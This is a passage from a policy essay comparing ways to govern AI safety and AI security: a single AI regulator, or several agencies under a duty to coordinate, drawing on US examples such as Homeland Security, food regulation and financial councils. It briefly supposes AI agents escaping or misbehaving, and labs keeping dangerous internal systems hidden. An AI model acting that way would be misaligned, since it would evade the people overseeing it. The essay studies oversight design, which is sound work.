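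A wider security mandate could also blur priorities. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* argues that a clear distinction between the two helps funders divide money between work on accidental failures and work on deliberate attacks. If "security" covers both, an agency under pressure after a major hack could move its alignment researchers to other work without appearing to neglect its mandate.

### One AI body

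Spain and Poland have chosen to create new AI bodies, and the EU's AI Office covers both safety and security for general-purpose models. With a single body, no one would have to decide at the start whether an attacker was involved. The tenant, the hosting company and a worried laboratory employee could all contact the same office.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) examines why several agencies often share responsibility for one problem, and gives reasons to doubt that merging agencies solves such problems. Much of the analysis applies to AI, although the paper does not discuss it.

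Freeman and Rossi's main example of a merger is the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created from parts of more than 40 agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Disputes over drug trafficking and immigration continued after the merger, and government auditors warned that unclear responsibilities could endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi concluded that a merger may just move a conflict between agencies into a single agency. The safety and security departments of a single AI regulator could disagree about an escaped AI agent just as two separate agencies would.

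A merger also removes a second chance to notice a problem. If one agency fails to enforce the safety rules on an offshore oil rig, a Coast Guard inspection might still reveal the danger. Similarly, a security agency might notice a misbehaving AI agent that a product regulator had missed. A single AI body would have to replace the knowledge of lifts, medicines and cars that existing regulators have built up over decades.

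### A duty to coordinate

Freeman and Rossi prefer to keep several agencies and make them work together. ACUS, a US federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work, based its recommendation of joint rules, agreements between agencies and requirements that agencies consult each other on their research.

Shared responsibility is normal in American government. The average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, but most joint policymaking is voluntary.

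American food regulation has a division much like the one between AI safety and AI security. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture set standards to keep food safe, while the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for food "security", which includes assessing vulnerabilities and planning responses to threats. Fifteen agencies had some role in food safety when Freeman and Rossi wrote. Government auditors had criticised the system in 2008 for inconsistent oversight and poor coordination, so dividing the work by subject is not enough to prevent these problems.

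A duty to coordinate can be weak or strong. American pesticide law says the environmental regulator "may consult" other agencies, which it could probably do without that provision. The Endangered Species Act is stronger because it requires federal agencies to consult wildlife specialists before taking major actions that could harm protected species. An agency that ignores the specialists' advice risks penalties or defeat in court, so the advice works almost like a veto.

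For AI, a strong duty could require a product regulator to send every report of unexplained behaviour to the national cybersecurity agency, and to explain publicly why it rejects any of that agency's advice. The cybersecurity agency would have to send its own reports to the regulator. Either agency could then notice that similar AI agents had caused trouble in a factory and a hospital.

Under this approach, each agency may wait for the other to act. Freeman and Rossi cite another legal scholar, Jason Marisam, who argued that such neglect is the most common result of giving two agencies the same job. Laws requiring coordination can also make it harder to tell who in the executive branch is accountable, as Shah (2018) warned in *Congress's Agency Coordination*. Naming a lead agency for the first days of an incident would reduce both problems.

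Coordination also cannot create a power that none of the agencies has. If neither a product regulator nor a cybersecurity agency has the authority to inspect an unreleased model, regular meetings between them will not give them that authority.

American financial regulation had a similar problem before 2010. Five federal agencies shared the work, and critics complained that they duplicated one another while some nonbank financial companies escaped regulation. Congress responded by creating a council of regulators that could place large nonbank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Legislators could let a similar council assign a dangerous internal AI system to an existing regulator and give that regulator the power to inspect the system and order changes. The council would still depend on the laboratory, or someone inside it, to reveal that the system existed.
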